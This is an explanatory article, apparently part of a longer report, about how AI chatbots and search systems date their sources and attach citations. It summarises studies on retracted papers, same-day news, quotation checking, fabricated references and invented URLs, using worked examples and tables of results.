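Retractions need a similar lookup, because a journal can retract a paper years after publication, for example over unreliable data, without changing its publication date. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in May 2026, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent retractions. Between June and September 2025, they asked each tool for an overview of each paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

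ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude got all five right for 7 papers, and ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are all built for researchers, didn't get all five right for any paper. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in its overview or article list for 8 of the 15 topics, and Microsoft Copilot did so for 2. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that developers don't regularly synchronise with retraction records.

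The scores don't isolate one skill. A tool could pass the overview questions because its search never found the paper, and the last question revealed that the paper was retracted. The test also excluded paid versions. A system can avoid this error without a better model by looking up each paper in Crossref or PubMed, two databases that record retractions, before citing it.

### Same-day news

Dates are hardest to handle for events that are only hours old. The largest recent test is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots with web search answered all of them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and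 GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

In a separate test with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so models could often work out the answer without having seen the news. In a one-day test in April, removing the options lowered scores by 16–17% on average. The main scores therefore probably overstate accuracy on ordinary questions.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy in Hindi, compared with 88.9–91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Over 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing suitable or used a different source on the same subject. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors came from India. BBC Hindi gave 7%, but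 a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%.

The audit measured agreement with the BBC article, so it counted that answer as wrong, although the other figure may have been defensible. The BBC also restricts AI crawlers. GPT-5 and Claude almost never cited it, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its responses. The ranking therefore partly reflects which chatbots could reach the original article.

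The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues took questions about US and Canadian news and changed one fact in each. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions fell to 70% (Grok 4), 55% (Gemini 3 Pro), 46% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 19% (GPT-5). Gemini noticed 80% of the false details and Grok 59%, but Grok more often found the right facts anyway. A system therefore has to find a recent source and check the details in the question against it.

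### Public services

Government rules change often, and people act on what they read about them. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, published *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests how accurately models answer questions about these rules. The researchers generated 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the UK government's website. Of the 11 models tested, four ChatGPT models answered 500 of the questions and the other seven answered 7,355. The models had no search, so the test measured the reliability of their memory and not of answers with citations.

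The score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of a model's claims supported by the expected answer with the share of expected facts the model gave. Models averaged 0.75 to 0.87, but a minority of very bad answers pulled these averages below the medians, which ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. No model declined more than 1.6% of the questions. The Open Data Institute concluded that giving no advice on such matters is better than giving bad advice.

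The Open Data Institute published examples of wrong answers from language models. One, from Llama 3.1 8B, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Another, from Qwen3-32B to a pregnant woman, was that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Scotland replaced that grant with its own in 2018, so the model may have repeated outdated information rather than inventing it.

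The benchmark also goes out of date. Its expected answers stay fixed when gov.uk changes, so a model that gives the new rule can lose points. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge this and plan regular updates. Anyone who reuses an old test needs to check its answers against the current pages first.

Real users' questions avoid some of the problems of generated ones. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The service then decided to start opening the assistant to all GOV.UK app users.

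### When the newest source is not the best

The best source is the one that applies to the date in the question. For a question about a 2025 tax return, a newer announcement about 2026 is the wrong source. A newer document can also amend part of an older one and leave the rest in force. Shah and colleagues included 48 such pairs of internet standards, and the judges usually recognised that the older standard still applied. When they wrongly decided that it no longer applied, the two titles were nearly identical.

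Recency is most useful for choosing between sources that cover the same period and have similar authority. In other cases, the newer source may be the wrong one to use. A proposed law may be newer than the law in force, and a recent blog post may repeat an old figure that the official page has already corrected. For a question about the history of a scientific scandal, the retracted paper may be the best source, provided the answer states that the journal retracted it.

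### A usable as-of line

An as-of line should give the answer's as-of date, the period and place the fact applies to, and the source's publication or revision date. It should also state when the system last read the source. For the tax question, it could look like this:

> As of 3 March 2026, the standard deduction for a single filer in US federal tax year 2025 is $15,750, which replaces the earlier amount of $15,000. The source is the IRS page on 2025 deductions, read on 3 March 2026. The page's revision date is unknown.

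The as-of date is the day the system last checked the source, which may be much earlier than the day it answers. An answer from the adviser's June 2025 copy is correct only "as of June 2025", even if the chatbot writes it in March 2026. If an answer uses several sources, either the whole answer takes the date of the oldest check or each statement needs its own date.

The program should fill in these dates from its records, because a model can get them wrong. GPT-OSS-120B misstated even its own knowledge cutoff. If a page has no date, the program should note that in the line, because a reader could otherwise mistake the day the crawler copied the page for the day someone wrote it.

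## Attaching a source to each statement

Once a system has suitable documents with known dates, it has to show which document supports which part of the answer. The builder decides which statements need a source and how much text each citation should cover, then chooses a method for attaching the sources. The methods differ mainly in when the system picks the source and whether the model or ordinary software copies the evidence.

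### Which statements need a source

Most research takes a statement as given and looks for the right source to attach to it. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) points out that few studies ask which statements should have a source, and that most of those concern academic writing. The paper takes its categories from Wikipedia, where editors tag unsourced statements with labels such as "medical citation needed". Wikipedia's customs also exempt some statements, and the instructions that *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) gives to language models include exemptions for common knowledge and for the plot of a work when the article is about that work.

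Leaving common knowledge uncited is riskier for a chatbot than for an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia can omit the source because nobody will dispute the fact, but a model can write a false sentence that sounds as familiar as a true one. A safer rule is to require a source for anything a reader could check and find false. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to this rule in a test of medical answers. They count a sentence as a claim if it makes a complete, checkable clinical point for which a reader would expect a source. Questions, transitions, background remarks and refusals don't count.

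Some unsupported statements also matter more than others. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) rates claims in answers to veterinary questions from 1 to 5 by the harm that could follow if a vet acted on a wrong one. A drug dose gets 5, and the expansion of an abbreviation gets 1. The paper uses the ratings to score finished answers, but a developer could use the same scale to remove uncited doses and keep uncited expansions of abbreviations. The cutoff would be rough because the veterinary experts agreed only moderately on the ratings.

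The builder also needs a rule for questions the documents don't answer. Khan and Bhuyan told their model to reply "I don't know". *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant. This gives users more answers, but they have to notice that the citation is missing and understand why. A visible label such as "no source found" would be clearer.

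### How much text one citation covers

A citation in an answer can apply to everything above it, to a paragraph, to a sentence or to one claim within a sentence. If the sources are listed at the end, the reader has to work out which one supports which statement. GPT-4.1 mini often listed its sources this way in the medical test. Zhang and colleagues found that 49.6% of the model's claims had a citation when each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it, and 86.3% of claims in the same answers had one when each citation could count for up to five. Anyone comparing such figures needs to know how many claims each citation could count for.

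In the source, a citation can point to a whole document, a paragraph or a sentence. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and only 12% single sentences. A link to a long medical guideline is hard to check, so citing single sentences looks like an improvement. But a sentence often depends on its neighbours. Suppose a swimming pool's website, invented for this example, contains these lines:

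1. The Harbour Pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays.
2. From June to August it opens an hour earlier.
3. Children under eight must swim with an adult.

Someone who reads the whole notice can easily tell that the pool opens at 6 a.m. on a Tuesday in July, but no single line supports that. Line 1 gives the wrong hour for July, and line 2 gives neither the name of the pool nor the hour.

Wang (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, compared citations to passages of different lengths in models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and found that citing paragraphs worked best. Moving from sentences to the best unit improved citation quality by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed whether the answers were correct. When a claim rested on a small or moderate amount of evidence, citing only sentences hurt larger models more, which Wang attributes to their skill at combining information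 from several sentences. A reasonable compromise is to have the model cite a paragraph and then highlight the most relevant sentences for the reader.

If an answer uses figures from only some rows of a database table, the citation should identify those rows, and often the query that produced them and the version of the data. Silvello knows of no current system that supports this (*Data Citation for Large Language Models*, 2026).

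### Citing while writing

The most common method is the one from Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, in which the model cites numbered passages as it writes. The program then turns each number into a link. Suppose a parent asks when the Harbour Pool opens on a Tuesday in July and whether a seven-year-old can swim alone. With the three lines in the prompt, a good answer would be:

> On a Tuesday in July the pool opens at 6 a.m. (1, 2). A seven-year-old must swim with an adult (3).

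The program can reject any number that isn't on the list, so every link leads to a passage the system supplied. Models rarely cite a missing source anyway. In the veterinary test, between 0% and 2.1% of each model's citations did so. The method doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the statement, or that the model relied on it. Details of the prompt also matter. Khan and Bhuyan asked for exactly one citation per sentence, which would have halved the evidence cited for the 6 a.m. opening.

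Some systems let the model search again as it writes. According to Schreieder and colleagues, Self-RAG trains the model to produce special tokens that trigger a search when it needs more evidence, and then to criticise and revise its own text. This suits long answers, where the need for a fact may become clear only partway through.

### Writing first and searching afterwards

A system can also let the model write a complete draft and look for sources later. RARR, the best-known example, uses sub-questions about the draft to find evidence, as Zhao and colleagues describe. It then compares the draft with that evidence and edits the text where necessary. If the model drafts an answer about the pool from memory, the process might go like this:

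| Draft | Question for the search | Line found | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays. | When does the Harbour Pool open on weekdays? | 1 | The pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays (1). |
| Children under ten must swim with an adult. | Up to what age must children swim with an adult? | 3 | Children under eight must swim with an adult (3). |

The revision corrected the age, which the model had invented. But the parent still gets the wrong opening time, and the citation makes it look reliable. The search missed line 2 because its questions came from the draft, which didn't mention July. A more thorough system would also search with the parent's own question. It would look for evidence against each statement too, because a search for support can easily stop at the first page that supports the statement.

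This method works on any text, even answers from a model that had no documents. The system can also delete what it can't confirm instead of correcting it. CaLM, another system in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, does this. However, when a statement is left unchanged, its citation shows where a reader can check it, not where the model got it.

### Comparing the two orders

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four sets of tasks. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. For each approach, the table gives the results for the simplest version that included a search. Coverage is the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer. Correctness combines the share of attached citations that are right with the share of right citations that the system found.

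| Task | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, short texts (ALCE) | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| Open questions, long texts (LongBench-Cite) | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| Sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Citing afterwards covered more sources than citing during writing on every task, although the difference on scientific papers was tiny. It was clearly less correct on two tasks and about equal on the others. More elaborate methods increased the trade-off for claims that needed verifying. Citing during writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, compared with 77% and 74% for citing afterwards. But on short texts, the elaborate method that cited afterwards did about twice as well on both measures,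 so a builder can't assume that improving one always worsens the other.

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where each citation has to be right. In their human evaluation of a small model, sources supported every claim in 78% of answers when the model cited afterwards, compared with 69% when it cited during writing. But evaluators also found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the collection in 37% of answers when the model cited afterwards and 41% when it cited during writing.

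Some of the results are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage in almost the same words as citation recall, the share of correct sources that the system finds. Yet on long texts, citing after writing scored 78% for coverage and 9% for recall. On short texts, it scored 88% for correctness without a search and 34% with one. The way the researchers adapted each set of tasks may have affected the scores as much as the order of writing and citing did.

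Stronger models may also have overcome the low coverage seen when models cite as they write. In the 2026 medical test, 11 of 14 models attached a citation to at least 92% of their claims while writing. That test counted claims with any citation rather than correct sources found, so the figures aren't directly comparable. For the small model, adding a search made more difference on some tasks than the order of writing and citing. When the model cited as it wrote, adding a search raised its correctness in verifying claims from 27% to 77%.

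### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues proposed a third order in 2024, which they call "attribute first, then generate". The system selects the relevant sentences from the documents, and the model then writes its answer from those sentences alone, so the source of each sentence in the answer is fixed before the model writes it. For the parent's question, the system would select all three lines about the pool and drop the rest of the page, such as prices. The model would then write the sentence about opening times from lines 1 and 2, and the sentence about children from line 3.

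*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared an implementation of this idea with Gemini and with GPT-4 combined with Google's Vertex, both of which added citations after writing. When the evidence came first, 95–100% of citations supported their statements, a significantly higher rate than for the other two systems. Citations also covered only 43.4% of what GPT-4 with Vertex wrote and 15.0% of what Gemini wrote. The systems differed in more than the order of steps, and those other differences may explain part of the gap. The models are also now two years old.

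This method limits what the model can draw on, but the model can still misread a selected sentence or add a detail from memory. The answer also depends on which sentences are selected. If the system misses line 2, the model will write "7 a.m." and cite line 1, and it will have no way to detect the error.

### Exact positions in a document

In all these methods, the model can still make a mistake when it copies evidence. Some developers avoid this by having the model only point to the evidence, while ordinary software copies it. Anthropic offers this feature in its API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) described the feature's January 2025 launch and traced the idea to "Deterministic Quoting", a pattern Matt Yeung published in April 2024.

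Anthropic's *Citations* page explains the steps. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on. The software splits the documents into sentences, and the model writes its answer and marks the sentences that support it in an internal format. The software then converts those marks into positions and copies out the text. In one example, the whole document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the user asks about the colours, the function returns the statement that the grass is green in this form:

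| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer | the grass is green |
| Cited text | The grass is green. |
| Document | 0 |
| Start position | 0 |
| End position | 20 |

Counting starts at zero, and the end position is the first character after the quotation, so the cited text is 20 characters long, including the space after the full stop. For PDFs, the function returns page numbers instead. A developer can also supply text in ready-made blocks, which the software doesn't split further, making it easy to cite paragraphs, as Wang's results suggest.

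Because software copies the text, the quotation contains only words from the document. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic guarantees that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, but not that the quoted sentence supports the statement. Some statements may also have no citation. On the current page, Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check that each field has a citation, because the API doesn't guarantee one. It also warns that a prompt demanding only JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations.

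The function also can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. The developer can add a title and background information, such as a revision date, which the model can use but can't cite.

There is little independent evidence on how much better the function is than a good prompt. Anthropic (2025) reported that it outperformed most systems developers had built themselves and improved recall by up to 15%. Anthropic's customer Endex, a financial software company, reported that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero, but both companies have an interest in the product.

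### Checking quotations by string matching

If a model has no such function, its builder can ask it to copy the supporting words, then have a program search for them in the source. This check takes little computation and needs no second model. The program should ignore trivial differences, such as capitalization, extra spaces and the style of quotation marks. It may also accept an ellipsis if the words on each side appear in the source in the same order.

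Kartáč and colleagues applied this check to six models, giving each one 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service and up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word excerpt and the lines it came from. The last column of the table shows the excerpts that neither appeared in the source nor faithfully paraphrased it.

| Model | Exact match | Exact match or ellipsis | Neither in the source nor a faithful paraphrase |
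|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 92% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84% | 87% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 95% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 82% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42% | 49% | 14.5% |

Most of the excerpts that failed to match were not invented. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes quoted the right words but cited the wrong lines. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, paraphrasing about 23% of its excerpts and fabricating more than 14% in whole or in part. A language model sorted the failed matches into these types and agreed with human labels 89% of the time, so the smallest percentages are approximate.

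The task also affects the rate. In the medical test, 94% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched exactly, compared with 80% in the veterinary test. The medical answers were two or three sentences long and drew on a few sections of a guideline, while the veterinary answers averaged more than 30 excerpts. A builder should therefore measure the rate on answers as long as the ones users will get.

### Real quotations, incomplete support

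The September 2026 medical test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much can go wrong after a quotation has passed the check. They had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each of 14 models received the same relevant sections and had to end every claim with a short quotation from them. A program checked the quotations. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether each quotation supported every point of its claim, without seeing the rest of the guideline. The table shows eight of the models, and each figure is a share of all the claims that model made.

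| Model | With a real quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported, counting evidence found later | Fully supported after a change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% | 46% |
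| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% | 8% |

Every quotation that Claude Opus 5 gave was real, but its quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims and partly supported nearly all the rest. Long sentences were part of the reason, because more than half of its claims with quotations had 35 words or more. Even among claims under 25 words, though, its quotations fully supported 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

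The missing evidence was usually in the guideline. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge model to search the guideline sections for the unsupported details, and it returned real passages for most of them. If the judge model interpreted those passages correctly, 85% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a basis in what it had read. Its main problem was therefore quoting too little, which is much less serious than inventing details, although a reader can't tell the two apart without opening the guideline.

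The prompt's request for a "short" quotation was partly responsible. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11 percentage points, and the quotations became about a quarter longer. This is probably the easiest improvement a builder can make. The new wording did not help GPT-4.1 mini overall, because the model then attached citations to fewer of its claims.

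The exact percentages depend on the judge model. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with two human annotators on about 90% of a sample of 70, but a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, gave all 14 models lower scores. The questions were also relatively easy, because each came from a passage in the guidelines.

The veterinary study found a similar gap with human judges. Kartáč and colleagues discarded the parts of answers whose excerpts they couldn't find in the source, then had vets and veterinary students assess a sample of the rest. These judges found almost half of the claims unsupported by the excerpts.

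### How an exact quotation can mislead

Zhang and colleagues classified the errors in 3,145 claims that lacked full support. About 87% of the claims added something that the quotation didn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks. Its quotation began "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and didn't mention 12 weeks. The quotation also started mid-sentence, so a reader can't see which patients this part of the guideline covers.

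In about 9%, the claim made a recommendation stronger than it was in the source, for instance by changing "should" to "must". In about 4%, it extended a statement to a wider group, for instance by applying advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. A few claims turned an association into a cause. These errors are less common than additions but harder to notice, because the claim and the quotation share nearly all their words.

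Other misleading quotations fully support the claim. "The Harbour Pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays" is an exact quotation that supports the same statement in the answer. But the next line of the source gives an exception that applies in July, so the quotation misleads a parent who asks about that month. A string match can't detect this, and neither can a judge model that sees only the claim and the quotation. The support rates in the medical test therefore don't show how often models left out an exception.

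A quotation can also mislead by omitting whose claim it is. An article that debunks a rumour usually repeats the rumour word for word, so a system could quote a fact-checker in support of a claim they reject. GopherCite's quotation of the Red Bull slogan was misleading for a similar reason.

Ellipses can reverse the meaning of a quotation. Suppose a leaflet states, "This medicine is safe for adults but not for pregnant women." The quotation "This medicine is safe for … pregnant women" would pass the medical test's check, which requires only that the parts have at least ten characters each and appear in order. A stricter program could reject ellipses, or allow them only between complete sentences.

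Quoting whole sentences is better than quoting fragments, and a reader who can see the text around a quotation can spot many of these problems. The program can display the surrounding paragraph with the quoted words highlighted, and it should also give that paragraph to any judge model. Displaying the paragraph gives the reader more to read, so it makes most sense for statements that could do serious harm if wrong.

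### Training a model to cite

Developers can also train a model to cite sources. Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of studies did some model training, usually by having the model imitate good examples. FRONT, for instance, trains models on examples with specific supporting quotations, which then guide the citations.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses it for deep research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Its citation reward is

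R_cite = 0.6 × F̄₁ + 0.4 × R_fmt

where F̄₁ measures the content of the citations, with a judge model checking them against the sources, and R_fmt measures their structure. Two fifths of the reward thus depend on structure rather than on support. The judge model's instructions are also lenient. They define a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. By that standard, the aspirin claim might well earn full marks, so the model would have little reason to find evidence for the last detail.

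*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids a judge model by using a task with a known answer. The model, Qwen3-4B, is given a passage with a missing citation, searches for papers and selects one. It makes eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt receives an all-or-nothing reward for the final choice. Training favours the attempts that did better than the others. This reward is harder to game than a judge model's score, but it can penalise a good choice, because another paper may support the passage equally well.

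Training on either reward can improve only what that reward measures. WebGPT's reward for convincing references had the same weakness. A builder who trains on a citation reward should therefore test the result with a different judge, preferably a human.

### Tracing text to training data

When a model answers from memory, it has no retrieved passage to cite, and its information came from its training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches that text for word-for-word matches with the model's output. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. A match proves that the words appeared in the training text, but not that they are true or that the model relied on that page. A common phrase may match thousands of pages, and the search may miss the source of a fact that the model has reworded.

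Other methods estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Silvello objects that they require a lot of computation, are approximate, and produce output that is nothing like a citation. A reader gets a list of documents with small weights instead of one page to check. These methods are also realistic only for open models with documented training text, which rules out most commercial chatbots. They are more useful for other purposes of citation, such as crediting the people who created the data.

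Schreieder and colleagues describe source-aware training, a method by Khalifa and colleagues in which a model learns to associate facts with document identifiers during pretraining and is then trained further to cite those identifiers. If the pool's notice carried the identifier "harbour-pool-3", the model could later write that identifier after the opening hours. But it would recall the identifier from memory, just as it recalls a birthday, so it could give the wrong one or one that belongs to no document. The program would have to look up every identifier before showing it to a reader.

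## Citations to sources that do not exist

A fabricated source is a page, paper or court case that a model cites but that never existed. A dead link, by contrast, once led to a real page that has since moved or disappeared. Readers may see the same error message in both cases, but the remedy for dead links is a fresher search index, while fabricated sources call for a system that doesn't let the model make them up.

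### References written from memory

A model can learn the parts of a journal reference that follow patterns, such as which journals cover a subject, who writes about it and what the titles sound like. But volume and page numbers are arbitrary, and so is much of the DOI, a permanent code that links to an article. A model that has to supply ten references but can reproduce only six real ones can invent convincing references to fill the gaps. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found an invented reference that listed only prominent scholars in the field as authors, though they had not written any paper together that year.

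Models also garble references to real papers. Fortune (2026) describes examples from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which a model had paraphrased the title, dropped or added coauthors, or guessed a first name from an initial. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from inventing a paper. The distinction is useful because readers can often find the real paper from a garbled reference.

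Language models invent references more often on less-studied subjects. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders for *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). It invented 35 of its 176 references. It made up 6% of those on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are much less studied. Of the 141 references to real works, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI.

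Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models on 10 March 2026 for 100 references each on the intensive care of brain patients. They switched search off and told the models not to invent anything. Grok-4 invented 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) examined 636 references from OpenAI's models and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The two studies' subjects differ too much for the results to show a trend.

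### Addresses invented after a search

A search gives the system real web addresses, and software can prevent invented ones by copying these into the answer, as it can when the model cites numbered passages. But some systems let the model write the address itself, and it can then reproduce one from its training data or make one up that fits a pattern. If a newspaper's addresses all consist of a date and a headline, a model can write a plausible address for an article it has only seen quoted on another site.

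Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 5% of the URLs that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not among their search results. The share was below 1% for Grok and zero for DeepSeek, whose records attach citations only to search results. Of the URLs that ChatGPT cited from outside its results, 89% led to working pages, so such a URL isn't necessarily false.

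The test of eight chatbots mentioned earlier found far worse results. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran it in February 2025, and CJR published it that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each chatbot an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the article in the first three results. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

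In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers cited URLs that led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's answers also cited fabricated or broken URLs, though the problem was much rarer with the other chatbots. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article. The Tow Center didn't distinguish fabricated URLs from dead ones. It also ran each query only once, on a task few users would give a chatbot, and these products have changed since.

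### A test for fabricated addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published a test in April 2026 that tries to separate them. Their free program, urlhealth, is 83 lines long and uses no language model. It works as follows:

1. Request the page. If the server returns it normally, the address is live.
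2. If the server answers "not found", look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is stale. If it has none, the address is probably fabricated.
4. If the server gives any other response, or none at all, the address is unknown.

Rao and colleagues used a broader version for their main measurements. They counted nearly every error or failed connection as "non-resolving" and looked up each of those addresses in the archive. They did not count cases where a server refused access, because many publishers block automated visitors.

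They applied this version to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The paper reports 53,090 addresses for this part, but its counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the collection the answers came from.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Probably fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
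| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

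Depending on the system, 5–18% of addresses didn't resolve, and 3–13% were probably fabricated. The two deep research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with plain search. However, Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight plain search systems. So the results don't show that deep research agents in general invent more addresses.

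A more informative comparison is within Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate rose from 4.8% with plain search to 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that writing a long report from many pages may lead the model to blend their addresses. Gemini's agent cited an average of 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 were probably fabricated. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which one or two were probably fabricated. Perhaps it cites only pages it has opened, but Rao and colleagues couldn't check this from outside.

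No failed address from the four GPT systems had an archived copy, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the models made them all up. This is plausible, since a search that returned real but outdated pages should have produced at least a few with archived copies. But the conclusion rests on only about 110 addresses. The researchers also extracted the addresses from the text automatically, so a stray character at the end of a real address could have made it fail and appear to have no archived copy.

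### Differences between fields

The second part of the study covered 168,021 URLs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the URLs didn't resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied most by field, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine, compared with 7.1% in medicine for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

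These addresses came from the search tools' records, not from the text the models wrote, so the 3–13% range for fabrication applies only to the ten systems in the first part. For the same reason, the differences between fields mainly reflect dead pages in the search results, not how often models invent addresses. Medical pages may fail more often because health organisations revise their guidance and reorganise their websites.

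### Are the fabrication rates too low or too high?

The main weakness of Rao and colleagues' test makes their fabrication rates too high. The test counts a real page as fabricated if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine archived it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, but they list it among their reasons for treating the rates as lower bounds.

The study by Amani and colleagues, which used the same categories, suggests how large this error is. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 addresses, all from its search results, and the test still labelled 121 of them (1.8%) as hallucinated. Most of these were probably false alarms, because a search tool is unlikely to return a page that never existed. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the label was twice as common for addresses from the search results (2.0%) as for other addresses (1.0%). If the test mainly detected invented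 addresses, the label would probably be more common for the other addresses.

If the false alarm rate in the April study was also around 2%, the 3% for the Claude models is weak evidence that they invented anything. False alarms on that scale can't explain Gemini's 13%. In the same experiment by Amani and colleagues, the test labelled only 0.2% of GPT-5.3's addresses and 0.1% of Grok-4.3's as hallucinated, so invented addresses may now be rare in some systems.

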